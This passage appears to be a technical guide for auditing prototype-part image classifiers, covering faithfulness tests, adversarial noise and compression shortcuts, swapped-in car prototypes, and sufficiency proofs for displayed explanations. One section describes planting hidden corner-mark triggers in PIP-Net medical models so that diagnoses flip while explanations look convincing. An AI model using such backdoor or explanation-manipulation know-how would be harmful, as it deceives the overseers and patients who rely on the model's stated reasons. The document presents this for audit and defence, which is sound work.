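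The choice between a box and a heat map affects how faithful the same network appears. FunnyBirds is a benchmark of computer-drawn birds from which researchers can delete a part, such as a beak or a wing, and see how the class total changes. One of its measures compares the importance an explanation gives each part with the effect of deleting it, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) report 0.75 for ProtoPNet's boxes and 0.83 for its similarity maps. They also found a programming error in the original benchmark, which had given the boxes a score of 0.24.

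Results for transformers are much worse. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) replaced each highlighted region of a bird with the image's average colour. A ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder still assigned the regions 83.7% of their original evidence, and ProtoViT assigned them 82.5%. In a separate test, the encoder received each region without the other patches. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and ProtoViT's from 82.5% to 0.7%.

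The networks had never seen isolated regions, which could explain part of that collapse. Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on such regions, but this raised accuracy only to 54.3% and 15.4%. ProtoViT's near-zero result also depends on which regions it receives, since it reached 44.8% with the larger parts that the researchers' own method had found. The likely cause is that transformer patches exchange information. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, 2026) finds that in modern pretrained vision transformers, the representation of each part contains information from the whole object. So a patch at the beak may match a prototype partly because of the wings.

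### Test the maps against formal rules

Wolf and colleagues approached the problem by proof. They checked ProtoPNet's maps against six rules, or axioms, for any method that gives each pixel a share of the credit for an output:

- **Sensitivity:** if changing a pixel changes the output, its share is not zero.
- **Dummy:** if the output never depends on a pixel, its share is zero.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the output for this image and the output for a comparison image.
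- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two pixels never changes the output, they have equal shares.
- **Implementation invariance:** two models that always give the same outputs have the same shares.

The 3 × 3 example breaks the dummy rule because the map gives most credit to a pixel with no influence. The maps break completeness because they spread 49 values over the image when the network uses only the best one. They break sensitivity because the 5% threshold gives no credit to pixels outside the box, even those that affect the score. The logarithm in the similarity formula breaks linearity between the distances and the class totals. This fault seems less serious, since the totals are still a weighted sum of the displayed scores.

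Wolf and colleagues use Shapley values to satisfy all six rules. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding it to every possible selection of the other pixels. In the 3 × 3 example, the top-left pixel gets all the credit. A real photograph has far too many selections to compute, so their method, ProtoPFaith, approximates the values. It also drops the logarithm, so it explains a slightly altered ProtoPNet.

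They then removed pixels from the prototypes' own training pictures and measured how far each picture moved from its prototype in latent space. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, removing pixels in the Shapley order moved the pictures more than 1,000 times as far as removing them in ProtoPNet's order. Xu-Darme and colleagues found a much smaller gap between good and bad maps, but they measured the score instead of the distance. Near an exact match, the score exaggerates tiny movements, falling from 9.21 to 6.81 when the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.001. That may explain part of the disagreement.

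The new maps indicate that the prototypes draw on most of the image, including large areas of background, rather than only a head or a wing. In the X-ray model, every prototype encoded general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues admit that these maps are harder to interpret. If the maps are accurate, much of what made the original display easy to read was an artefact of how the software drew it.

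### Repairs and what they cost

**Retraining against misalignment.** Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's box masked, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half the training images with grey or noise. In ProtoPNet, the two techniques together cut the fall in score on altered images from 23.7% to 1.7% and the shift of the box from 24.0% to 8.5%, without changing accuracy on unaltered photographs. The random rectangles alone cut the fall in score to 5.0% and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The penalty makes training about 40% longer, and at its strongest setting it lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by 10 points. ProtoPool barely improved. The receptive field remains as large as before, so the retrained network resists this kind of alteration but is not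 guaranteed to resist others.

Carmichael and colleagues shorten the encoder so that each latent patch has a smaller receptive field, meaning it depends on fewer pixels. Their model, PixPNet, calculates exactly which pixels those are and displays all of them. The smallest receptive field they report for their main bird results covers 9.7% of the image. At that size, restoring 13.0% of the pixels in the order given by this exact mapping recovered the full score, while the order given by the enlarged map required restoring 84.1%.

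"Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks" reports lower accuracy for PixPNet with smaller receptive fields, although it describes the model as localising "without sacrificing accuracy". PixPNet classifies 75.3% of birds correctly with a field of 9.7%, 79.8% with one of 52.5%, and 81.8% with one of 100%, which covers the whole image and so does not localise anything. Comparisons with older models may exaggerate the loss, because the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used test accuracy to guide training, and PixPNet's did not.

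A small receptive field guarantees that the score came from inside the marked area, but that area may still be the wrong part of the bird. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studied a related kind of model, which predicts named features before it predicts the species. Its encoder has a receptive field of only 33 × 33 pixels. For tail and leg features, the strongest response was within about 34 pixels of the correct part in fewer than 9% of cases.

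*ProtoMask* (2025) limits the receptive field differently, by cutting the image into segments before encoding. The display then depends on how well the segmentation works, and the model still needs a post-hoc map to show what matters within a segment.

Some newer architectures let developers split a score exactly among pixels or regions. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) compare whole images using an encoder built from "B-cos" layers. For any one image, the layers together amount to multiplying the pixels by a single table of weights, so developers can read off each pixel's contribution directly. The researchers prove that these maps of contributions obey all six axioms. SIC was 3.7 points less accurate than ordinary networks on dog breeds but within a point of them on chest X-rays.

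SIC's maps satisfy the axioms, but some are hard to read because they cover most of the stored X-ray. The maps were also not the best guide to the model's behaviour. On the FunnyBirds measure of part importance, SIC scored 0.72, while Opłatek and colleagues got 0.83 from ProtoPNet's similarity maps, though the two groups trained their models separately.

Tomczyk and colleagues propose IsoPartFormer, a transformer that encodes each part of the object separately. It adds separate terms for pairs of parts, so a contribution that needs both the beak and the wing counts only in the term for that pair. The class total is the exact sum of all these terms. On birds, the ranking of parts by the contribution the model assigned them had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by the actual effect of removing them, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder. Encoding the parts separately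 lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars. However, the step that divides the object into parts uses features computed from the whole image, so the outline of a part can still depend on pixels outside it.

### How to run the check

An overseer needs a copy of the model that returns similarity scores for altered images, because screenshots are not enough. The published tests have no pass marks, so the limits below are provisional values based on their results. The overseer should settle on final limits before testing.

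1. **Find the receptive field.** The developer can calculate it, or the overseer can measure it by changing input pixels one at a time and recording which latent patches respond. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) uses a brute-force "ping" of this kind to show the full receptive field of each prototype. A field much larger than the box is a warning, not yet a failure.
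2. **Choose the cases.** Draw a random sample of images that includes wrong predictions. For each displayed prototype, record the box, the score and the latent patch that produced it.
3. **Remove the inside of the box.** Replace it with the average colour, then with a blurred copy, then with noise, because any single filling may disturb the encoder in its own way. Do the same to a box of equal size elsewhere in the image. The display fails if the score falls no further than it does for the other box, or if more than half of it survives. In Tomczyk and colleagues' tests, models that encoded regions separately kept 6% to 20% of the evidence, and the rest kept 62% or more.
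4. **Change the outside.** Restore the box and run Sacha and colleagues' search on the other pixels. An average fall in score of more than 5% is a failure. ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoTree all met this limit after retraining. A change in the predicted class does not count, because other prototypes may depend on the altered pixels.
5. **Test the stored picture too.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the training photograph that supplied the prototype. Its crop comes from the same software and can be wrong even when the box on the new image is right.
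6. **Find out what failed.** Repeat the tests with another map, such as PRP or Shapley values. If that map passes, the developer should replace the display and can keep the model. If every map fails, or the only one that passes covers most of the image, the prototype does not stand for a part. The interface should then show the whole training image, without a box.

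## Check what a high similarity score means

Even if the highlighted region passes the previous check and the score did come from the bird's head, a high score means only that two lists of numbers are close together in latent space. A reader takes it to mean that two heads look alike, which ProtoPNet's training doesn't require. Training rewards small distances between a photograph and the prototypes of its own species, and the encoder can produce them from any feature that separates the species, including features that people can't see.

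In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a prototype network is readable only if it gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when a person finds them similar. They start from ordinary conversation. When someone justifies a judgement by pointing to a resemblance, the listener understands it only if both find the two things similar for the same reasons. Without that agreement, a person would have to interpret the network's latent representation, which nobody can read. The condition can fail in either direction, and they designed an experiment for each.

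### Noise and compression

Both experiments used ProtoPNets trained on the CUB birds with the original settings and one of three encoders, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or VGG-19. In the first, Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and picked a prototype with a sensible match, such as a prototype of a head matched to the bird's head. A search program then altered the pixels in 40 small steps so that the same prototype scored higher somewhere else, such as on the bird's stomach. No pixel changed by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In the published examples, the false matches have very high scores, and the network still classifies the species correctly.

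They then tried this on 200 photographs per network, and it worked on 99.5% of them with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The criterion for success was lenient, because moving any one of the five highest-scoring prototypes anywhere else in the grid was enough.

The second experiment tested whether patches that look alike to a person also score alike. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and applied strong JPEG compression to their training photographs, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. They then showed the networks test photographs of those species with and without the compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person. In the published examples, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply on the uncompressed version, and other prototypes rose to the top. Accuracy also fell by 31 to 36 points:

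| Encoder | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained with half the species compressed, tested the same way | Same network, tested on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The middle column is higher than the first, probably because compression shows which half of the species a bird belongs to. The networks had learned to use this shortcut. The ResNet-18 network still got about 80% of the never-compressed species right, but it recognised only about 9% of the others when their photographs were uncompressed. The display didn't reveal the problem, because it still paired bird parts with bird parts. A shortcut is easy to spot when a prototype shows the word "portable" on an X-ray, but a prototype that responds to compression looks normal.

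The noise experiment requires full access to the model and someone who wants to mislead, whereas the compression experiment requires only training data from mixed sources, which is common. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the compression experiment more relevant for practitioners. They expect noise in MRI and ultrasound images to cause similar problems, where viewers are less likely to notice an absurd match than they are with birds, but they did not test medical images.

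They also tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it. This cut the success rate of the noise to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and 27.0% with ResNet-34, but it also cut accuracy by about 20 points. To counter the effect of compression, they compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species. The scores became much steadier, though not completely steady, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within two points of the figures in the first column.

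*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) explains why such small changes matter. An ordinary encoder has no useful limit on how far a slight change in the image can move its latent representation. If the latent representation could move at most L times as far as the image, a prediction that stays the same under every latent movement up to a distance ε would also stay the same under every image change up to ε/L. With ε = 0.5 and L = 10, the prediction would stay the same under image changes up to 0.05.

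Their training method penalises movements that exceed a chosen L. On handwritten digits, a prototype classifier trained this way kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of models without the limit to nearly zero. The method checks only randomly sampled points, so it gives no guarantee. The tests covered three small datasets and measured predictions, not explanations. The method also addresses only half of the condition, because a limit on L keeps nearly identical images close together in latent space but doesn't keep different images apart. In the extreme case of L = 0, the encoder gives every image the same numbers, and every image matches every prototype equally well.

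### Misleading prototypes in an accurate model

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, credit Hoffmann and colleagues as the first to question whether prototype networks are inherently interpretable, although Nauta and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgement. Baniecki and Biecek went further. With full access to ProtoViT bird classifiers, they made versions in which every prototype was a patch from a photograph of a car. They made another set with patches from 13 bird species that the model does not have to recognise. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs.

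| Encoder | Prototypes from the training birds | From other bird species | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

One of these models classified a photograph as a least auklet mainly because it matched the bird's eye to a car headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of a possible 4. It also matched blue plumage to blue bodywork. The prototypes in the middle column should worry an overseer more because their mismatches are harder to notice. They look like ordinary bird parts, but a patch displayed as typical of an auklet comes from some other bird.

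This rules out accuracy as evidence that a model's prototypes are meaningful, since a model can be nearly as accurate with prototypes that no one would accept as reasons. It does not prove that the prototypes of an unaltered model are meaningless. An auditor can detect this kind of substitution by checking the prototypes against the latent patches of the training photographs. PIP-Net stores no separate prototypes, so it cannot be altered this way.

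PIP-Net has a different weakness. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays to change their diagnosis whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image. The explanation changed little in some versions, while in others it showed convincing but false evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Depending on the encoder and dataset, the mark changed 75% to 97% of predictions, and accuracy on unmarked images fell by 0 to 6.4 points. Reviewing all the prototypes before deployment would not reveal the fault, because the reference images contain no marks. Only someone who controls the training can plant it, so an overseer has to consider who supplied the model and its data.

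Baniecki and Biecek suggest defending against these attacks with concept bottleneck models, which predict features named by people, such as "red beak", before they predict the class. These models have no stored patches to replace, and a reader can compare a named feature with the image. The argument is plausible but untested, as the two researchers knew of no attempts to plant hidden triggers in such models. Names can also be misleading, since tail and leg features in the CUB audit described earlier often responded to the wrong part of the bird. Baniecki and Biecek also suggest having people review and correct prototypes with a tool called ProtoPDebug, but they did not test it against these attacks.

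### Does a prototype stay on the same part?

Most overseers need to know how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scores for this. Both use the positions of 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and leg, that people have marked in the CUB photographs.

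- **Consistency:** For each prototype, the test goes through all test photographs of its species, centres a box of 72 × 72 pixels on the highest point of the heat map, and records which parts lie inside. The prototype is consistent if the same part lies inside in at least 80% of the photographs. The score is the percentage of prototypes that pass.
- **Stability:** The test adds random noise to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The score is the percentage of photographs in which it does, averaged over all prototypes.

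One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo had the bird's head in its box in 97% of photographs. Another wandered between wing, belly and feet, and no part appeared in more than about a third of them. With a ResNet-34 encoder, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
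| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, so more than two thirds of its prototypes did not match the same part in different photographs. If one of these prototypes were captioned "head", the caption would often be wrong for another photograph.

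Much of this inconsistency is avoidable. Huang and colleagues first changed ProtoPNet's similarity formula, discouraged overlap between prototypes of the same species and adjusted the training settings, which raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%. They then stopped prototypes from counting against other species. In the original design, a prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing must not match the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which pushes it away from wings in general. Removing that conflict raised consistency to 67.5%. The last few percentage points came from aligning the encoder's late layers with its early layers, which preserve positions better.

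Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to be more consistent, and that ProtoPNet is more accurate on species with more consistent prototypes. But the classifiers with car prototypes show that measuring accuracy cannot replace the test.

The scores also have limits. The box is centred on the enlarged heat map, so any location errors in the map carry over to the box. The box covers about a tenth of the image and can contain several parts at once, so a prototype can count as consistent without being specific to one part. The scores also require marked parts, which few datasets outside research have. Finally, a consistent prototype shows where the match is, but not which features of the part the network matched.

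### Colour, shape or texture?

Nauta and colleagues developed a way to find out which visual properties a match depends on. Their program makes five copies of an image and alters one property in each: hue, contrast, saturation, texture or shape. It changes the hue, reduces contrast and saturation, smooths fine detail to weaken texture, and shifts pixels along a wave to distort shape. It then scores each copy against the prototype at the same position as in the original image. A property's importance is the fall in score when that property is altered. If a match scores 4.0 on the original and 3.2 after the hue is changed, hue has an importance of 0.8 for that match.

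To make the five numbers comparable, the researchers tuned the alterations so that each moves the latent representations by the same distance on average. To describe a prototype overall, they average over all training images, giving more weight to images that match it well. Without this weighting, the many images that don't contain the part would make every property look unimportant.

In a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal for some prototypes and hardly at all for others. Several results contradicted what a viewer would assume:

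- A prototype that shows red webbed feet depends on hue and barely on shape. Its best matches among other species have red feet.
- A prototype that shows a red eye depends little on hue. Its best matches have dark and light stripes around the eye.
- A prototype from the spotted catbird, a green bird, responds to the dotted pattern and ignores the green.

Different photographs can also match one prototype for different reasons, so an overall description doesn't settle every case.

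The examples are more convincing than the statistics. Nauta and colleagues present a t-test as proof that the importance scores are the same for training and test images, but the tiny p-values they report would normally indicate a difference. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing away texture can blur a shape. The method can only detect causes that someone thought to vary, so none of the five alterations would have identified JPEG compression as the reason for a match, although an auditor who suspects compression could add a sixth alteration to test for it.

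Another approach estimates whether the two pictures look alike. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to agree with human judgements of visual similarity, because asking people was not feasible at that scale. An auditor could use these formulas to find pairs with a high similarity score but little visible resemblance, then have people look at them. The formulas also rely on neural networks, so they may make some of the same mistakes as the encoder.

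### Three models under mild changes

Schlinge and colleagues also tested how stable their ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net models were under small image changes that an ordinary camera or file format might cause. They combined slight changes in brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, noise and blur with light JPEG compression on every test image, then recorded how the five highest-scoring prototypes changed.

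PIP-Net's prototypes were the steadiest in both position and score, which its training on altered copies of each patch is partly meant to achieve. ProtoPNet was more sensitive when distinguishing ten kinds of animals than when distinguishing 200 bird species. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet relies on simple visual features when the task is easy enough to allow it.

No model did well on consistency, though PIP-Net did slightly better than the others. A prototype often seemed to represent one clear idea in a single photograph but several over the whole test set. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports the same problem in PIP-Net, whose users frequently encounter prototypes without a clear meaning, and proposes splitting such prototypes into their separate concepts. Schlinge and colleagues' ranking may not hold for the models as originally trained. For example, they gave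 PIP-Net a grid of 7 × 7 cells instead of the original 28 × 28.

### Why prototypes collapse

ProtoPNet's cluster cost, as described earlier, allows several of a species' prototypes to settle on the same part. Researchers call this prototype collapse.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute near-identical prototypes to a more general tendency called neural collapse. Even after a network classifies its training images correctly, the usual penalty for errors keeps shrinking as the gaps between classes widen. The easiest way to widen them is to pull the latent representations of all images in a class towards a single average. If all the patches of a cardinal are represented by nearly the same numbers, ten prototypes learned from them will be nearly the same too.

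Jia and colleagues call this "a geometric inevitability", which is too strong for networks as people train them in practice. The identical and nearly identical prototypes that Nauta and colleagues found made up less than 2% of all pairs from the same species. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) found that collapse varied greatly within DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels and uses prototypes internally. In the part that represents whole images, 98% of prototypes had collapsed, against 15.9% in the part that represents patches. The paper attributes collapse to training the encoder and the prototypes together on the same objective, which lets them minimize that objective through a shortcut, and recommends training the prototypes separately.

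Prototypes can also differ as lists of numbers and still respond to the same place. *OPAL* measures this with a score that is 0 when all of a class's prototypes peak in different cells of the grid and 1 when they all peak in the same cell. Many prototypes converged on one or two dominant regions when no mechanism made them compete for places.

### A geometric remedy

Earlier designs penalized similar prototypes, but the classification objective can outweigh that penalty. Jia and colleagues' model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes identical prototypes impossible by requiring all prototypes of a class to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another in latent space. If the K prototypes are the columns of a matrix U, then UᵀU = I, where I is the identity matrix. The set of all such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold. After each training step, the program adjusts the prototypes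 so that they stay on it.

AMP scores a patch by taking its dot product with a prototype and squaring the result. Training can reduce a prototype's weight to exactly zero, so each class keeps only as many prototypes as are needed. Most bird photographs activate three prototypes.

Prototypes at right angles to each other may still mean nothing to a person. If the prototypes have equal weights, rotating the whole set leaves a patch's class total unchanged, so classification alone doesn't favor prototypes that correspond to head, wing and tail over rotated mixtures of them. One patch can also score highly on several prototypes. Jia and colleagues therefore added two penalties, one for heat maps that spread out and one for those that overlap.

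| Model and images | Accuracy (ResNet-50) | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 84.0% | 56.0% | 42.0% |
| AMP, birds | 88.4% | 76.8% | 49.2% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| AMP, cars | 92.0% | 50.2% | 76.4% |

Without the right-angle rule, AMP's accuracy on birds fell to 85.2% and its consistency to 65.0%, so the rule accounts for much of the improvement. ProtoPNet's consistency here is far higher than the 15.1% to 31.6% that Huang and colleagues measured, so such scores are comparable only within one study. An auditor comparing two products has to test both with the same program.

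AMP's stability on birds is still only 49.2%, so its prototypes are unreliable under noise. AMP also drops ProtoPNet's projection step, so, like PIP-Net, it displays a training patch that scores highly on a prototype, not the prototype itself. Fifty people rated AMP's explanations as more varied, sufficient and concise than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet, but these ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seem.

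### Ordinary networks are fragile too

Defenders of prototype networks can reply that noise and compression disrupt every neural network, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that both are known weak spots. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) supports this reply by comparing prototype and ordinary models on images of ballots. Judged by accuracy alone, the prototype models were as vulnerable as the ordinary ones to attackers who could not see inside the model, so fragile accuracy is no reason to prefer an ordinary network.

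An explanation can mislead even when the prediction is right. In the experiment that moved a head prototype to the stomach, every prediction stayed correct and only the stated reason changed, so an overseer who monitored error rates would have seen nothing wrong. An ordinary classifier gives no reasons, so post-hoc explanations are a fairer comparison, and Baniecki and Biecek point out that researchers have manipulated those in similar ways. Prototype networks may be no worse in this respect, but an overseer who chose one for its built-in explanations has not gained the expected protection.

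The two faults also varied separately under the mild changes that Schlinge and colleagues tested. Removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes made the ranking of the remaining prototypes slightly more stable on birds and cars, but did not make its predictions more robust. In PIP-Net, the predicted class stayed fairly stable while the ranking of prototypes shifted more.

An overseer who alters test images should therefore record both the predicted label and the scores of the displayed prototypes. Rank changes alone can exaggerate the problem, because PIP-Net's top prototypes have nearly equal scores and easily swap places. If an invisible alteration changes the scores substantially but not the label, the match depends on something other than the visible resemblance.

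## Check whether the displayed prototypes settle the decision

Even if a network's boxes mark the right regions and its high scores reflect real resemblances, the display can leave out the evidence that decided the classification. A ProtoPNet for birds adds 2,000 weighted scores for each species, and a user usually sees ten or fewer. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) treats the correctness of such a model's reasoning as "fulfilled by design", because one computation produces both the prediction and the explanation. That holds for the full sum, but not necessarily for the few scores the user sees.

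### Two penguins with the same explanation

The penguin model of Soria and colleagues, described earlier, is small enough to check by hand. The table lists each prototype's weight for both species and its score in the two images.

| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
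| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In the first image, the totals are 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 for emperor and 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115 for royal. In the second, the emperor total rises to 10 × 6 + 10 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 137 while the royal total stays at 115. The prediction changes from royal to emperor, even though the royal beak is still the highest-scoring prototype.

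### What it takes to guarantee a prediction

A reader who sees the top k prototypes also knows that no hidden prototype scored higher than the lowest one shown. Soria and colleagues use this limit to test whether the displayed prototypes are sufficient to settle the decision. They give the hidden prototypes the scores within the limit that would most help a rival class, then check whether the predicted class still wins.

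If the display shows only the royal beak, the other four scores in the first image could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, emperor wins 216 to 120, so the display doesn't guarantee the prediction. Adding the second-highest prototype, the emperor neck patch with a score of 3, limits the remaining three scores to 3 or less. Royal then wins even in the worst case, 95 to 81, which guarantees the prediction. The display has to include this evidence for the wrong species because its low score limits all the scores ranked below it. The second image is closer, and guaranteeing its prediction takes four of the five prototypes.

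Soria and colleagues call such a set of facts an abductive latent explanation. It is a sufficient explanation whose facts concern an image's latent representation, such as its similarity to certain prototypes. They look for explanations in which dropping any one fact would break the proof. Earlier formal methods used pixels instead, but the computations are very slow, and readers learn little from a list of pixels.

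The hidden scores can also be limited by geometry. Each fact is then a pair, made up of one latent patch and one prototype, with the similarity between them. The distances between prototypes are fixed once training ends. If a patch z lies at a known distance from prototype p, the triangle inequality limits its distance from any other prototype q:

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

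For example, the patch showing the sparrow's head described earlier lay about 0.14 from the clay-coloured sparrow prototype. Suppose that prototype lies 0.6 from the Brewer's sparrow prototype. The patch must then be between 0.46 and 0.74 from the Brewer's prototype, and ProtoPNet's formula turns those distances into scores of 1.74 and 1.04. The actual score for the Brewer's prototype, 1.447, falls between them, so an explanation could leave out that score and still give bounds on its effect.

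A prototype's score is the highest over all patches, so the program has to bound it at every patch, which generally takes at least one pair per patch. The program adds pairs until the predicted class beats every other class in the worst case, then removes any pair that is unnecessary for the proof. A refinement draws a sphere around each prototype, with the known distance as its radius. The patch must lie where the spheres intersect, and each additional distance can shrink that region.

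### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average size of a guaranteed explanation for right and wrong predictions, first for explanations that list the top prototypes and then for those that use patch–prototype pairs found with the triangle inequality. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

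| Images | Prototypes (right) | Prototypes (wrong) | Pairs (right) | Pairs (wrong) | Pairs in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9 | none sampled | 6 | none sampled | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 | 1,000 |
| Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 | 16,320 |
| Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 | 96,040 |
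| Birds | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 | 98,000 |

The average guaranteed explanation needs more than ten prototypes, except on digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations from these models are misleading and that the guaranteed ones are arguably too long for people to interpret.

The first conclusion is too strong. Even with an average of 12 for correctly classified cars, many photographs could need ten or fewer. The proof also allows the hidden scores to take any combination of values within their limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce, so a shorter explanation might be sufficient even though this method cannot prove it. The results show that the usual display does not guarantee the prediction, but they do not show how often real photographs with nearly the same display receive different predictions.

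On every dataset where the sample contained wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. On birds and pets, the proof for a wrong prediction needed every pair in the model. Soria and colleagues suggest using length as a sign of uncertainty, which is reasonable. But a narrow lead over the runner-up also makes a proof longer, as the second penguin shows, and the lead takes only one subtraction to compute. An overseer should check that length catches errors the lead would miss before doing the extra computation.

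### Newer designs need fewer prototypes

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that measure similarity in other ways, including a Gaussian version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype has its own width as well as a position. The table gives the average number of prototypes that guaranteed a prediction. For PIP-Net, it uses the better of two methods.

| Model | Flowers | Pets | Birds | Accuracy on birds |
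|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 | 83.9% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 | 81.4% |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 | 82.5% |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 | 82.7% |

*Beyond L2* ranks PIP-Net first on all three datasets, but PIP-Net's explanations are the shortest only on flowers and birds. On pets, TesNet needed fewer prototypes than PIP-Net, using 4.4% of its 370, or about 16. On birds, PIP-Net needed an average of 18 prototypes with a standard deviation of 38, so most photographs probably need fewer than 18 and a few need far more.

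Two features of PIP-Net make the proofs short. Within each patch, the prototype scores add up to 1, so if two prototypes score 0.7 and 0.2, the others share the remaining 0.1. Most of the model's weights are also zero, and none is negative. Once the explanation lists every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, that class's total is exact, and only the other classes' totals still need an upper bound. An organisation that wants provable explanations should look for a design with few non-zero weights and no negative ones.

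The sizes also vary between trained models of the same design. ProtoPNet's average on birds was 239 in the first study (217 for right predictions and 352 for wrong ones) and 314 in the second. On flowers, its average fell from 288 in the first study to 199 in the second. An auditor should therefore measure the model that will be deployed. This is usually quick with top-k proofs, which took about two seconds or less per bird photograph. The geometric proofs are much slower. The version with spheres averaged 41 minutes per bird photograph for ProtoPNet, and both geometric methods ran out of time for TesNet and the Gaussian model.

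### Remove prototypes and watch the prediction

A simpler test is to set the scores of some prototypes to zero and recalculate the totals. This disturbs the model less than blacking out pixels, because it only removes terms from a sum.

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) removed one to five prototypes per image, chosen either by score or by contribution, which is the score multiplied by its weight. The table gives the percentage loss on birds. *Beyond Patches* describes this loss both as a fall in accuracy and as a fall in confidence. Some losses exceed the model's accuracy, so they cannot be percentage points of accuracy.

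| Model | Top one by score | Top five by score | Top one by contribution | Top five by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.2% | 52.0% | 9.4% | 75.5% |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt encoder | 0.0% | 54.1% | 5.1% | 92.8% |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 encoder | 0.1% | 2.4% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| PCMNet (their own model) | 41.8% | 75.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% |

An interface should sort prototypes by their contribution to the decision rather than by how well they match the image. In the PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder, the five highest-scoring prototypes had almost no effect on the outcome, while the five largest contributors accounted for most of it. A prototype can match an image very well and still have zero weight for the predicted class, so an auditor who sees a list sorted by score should ask for the weights.

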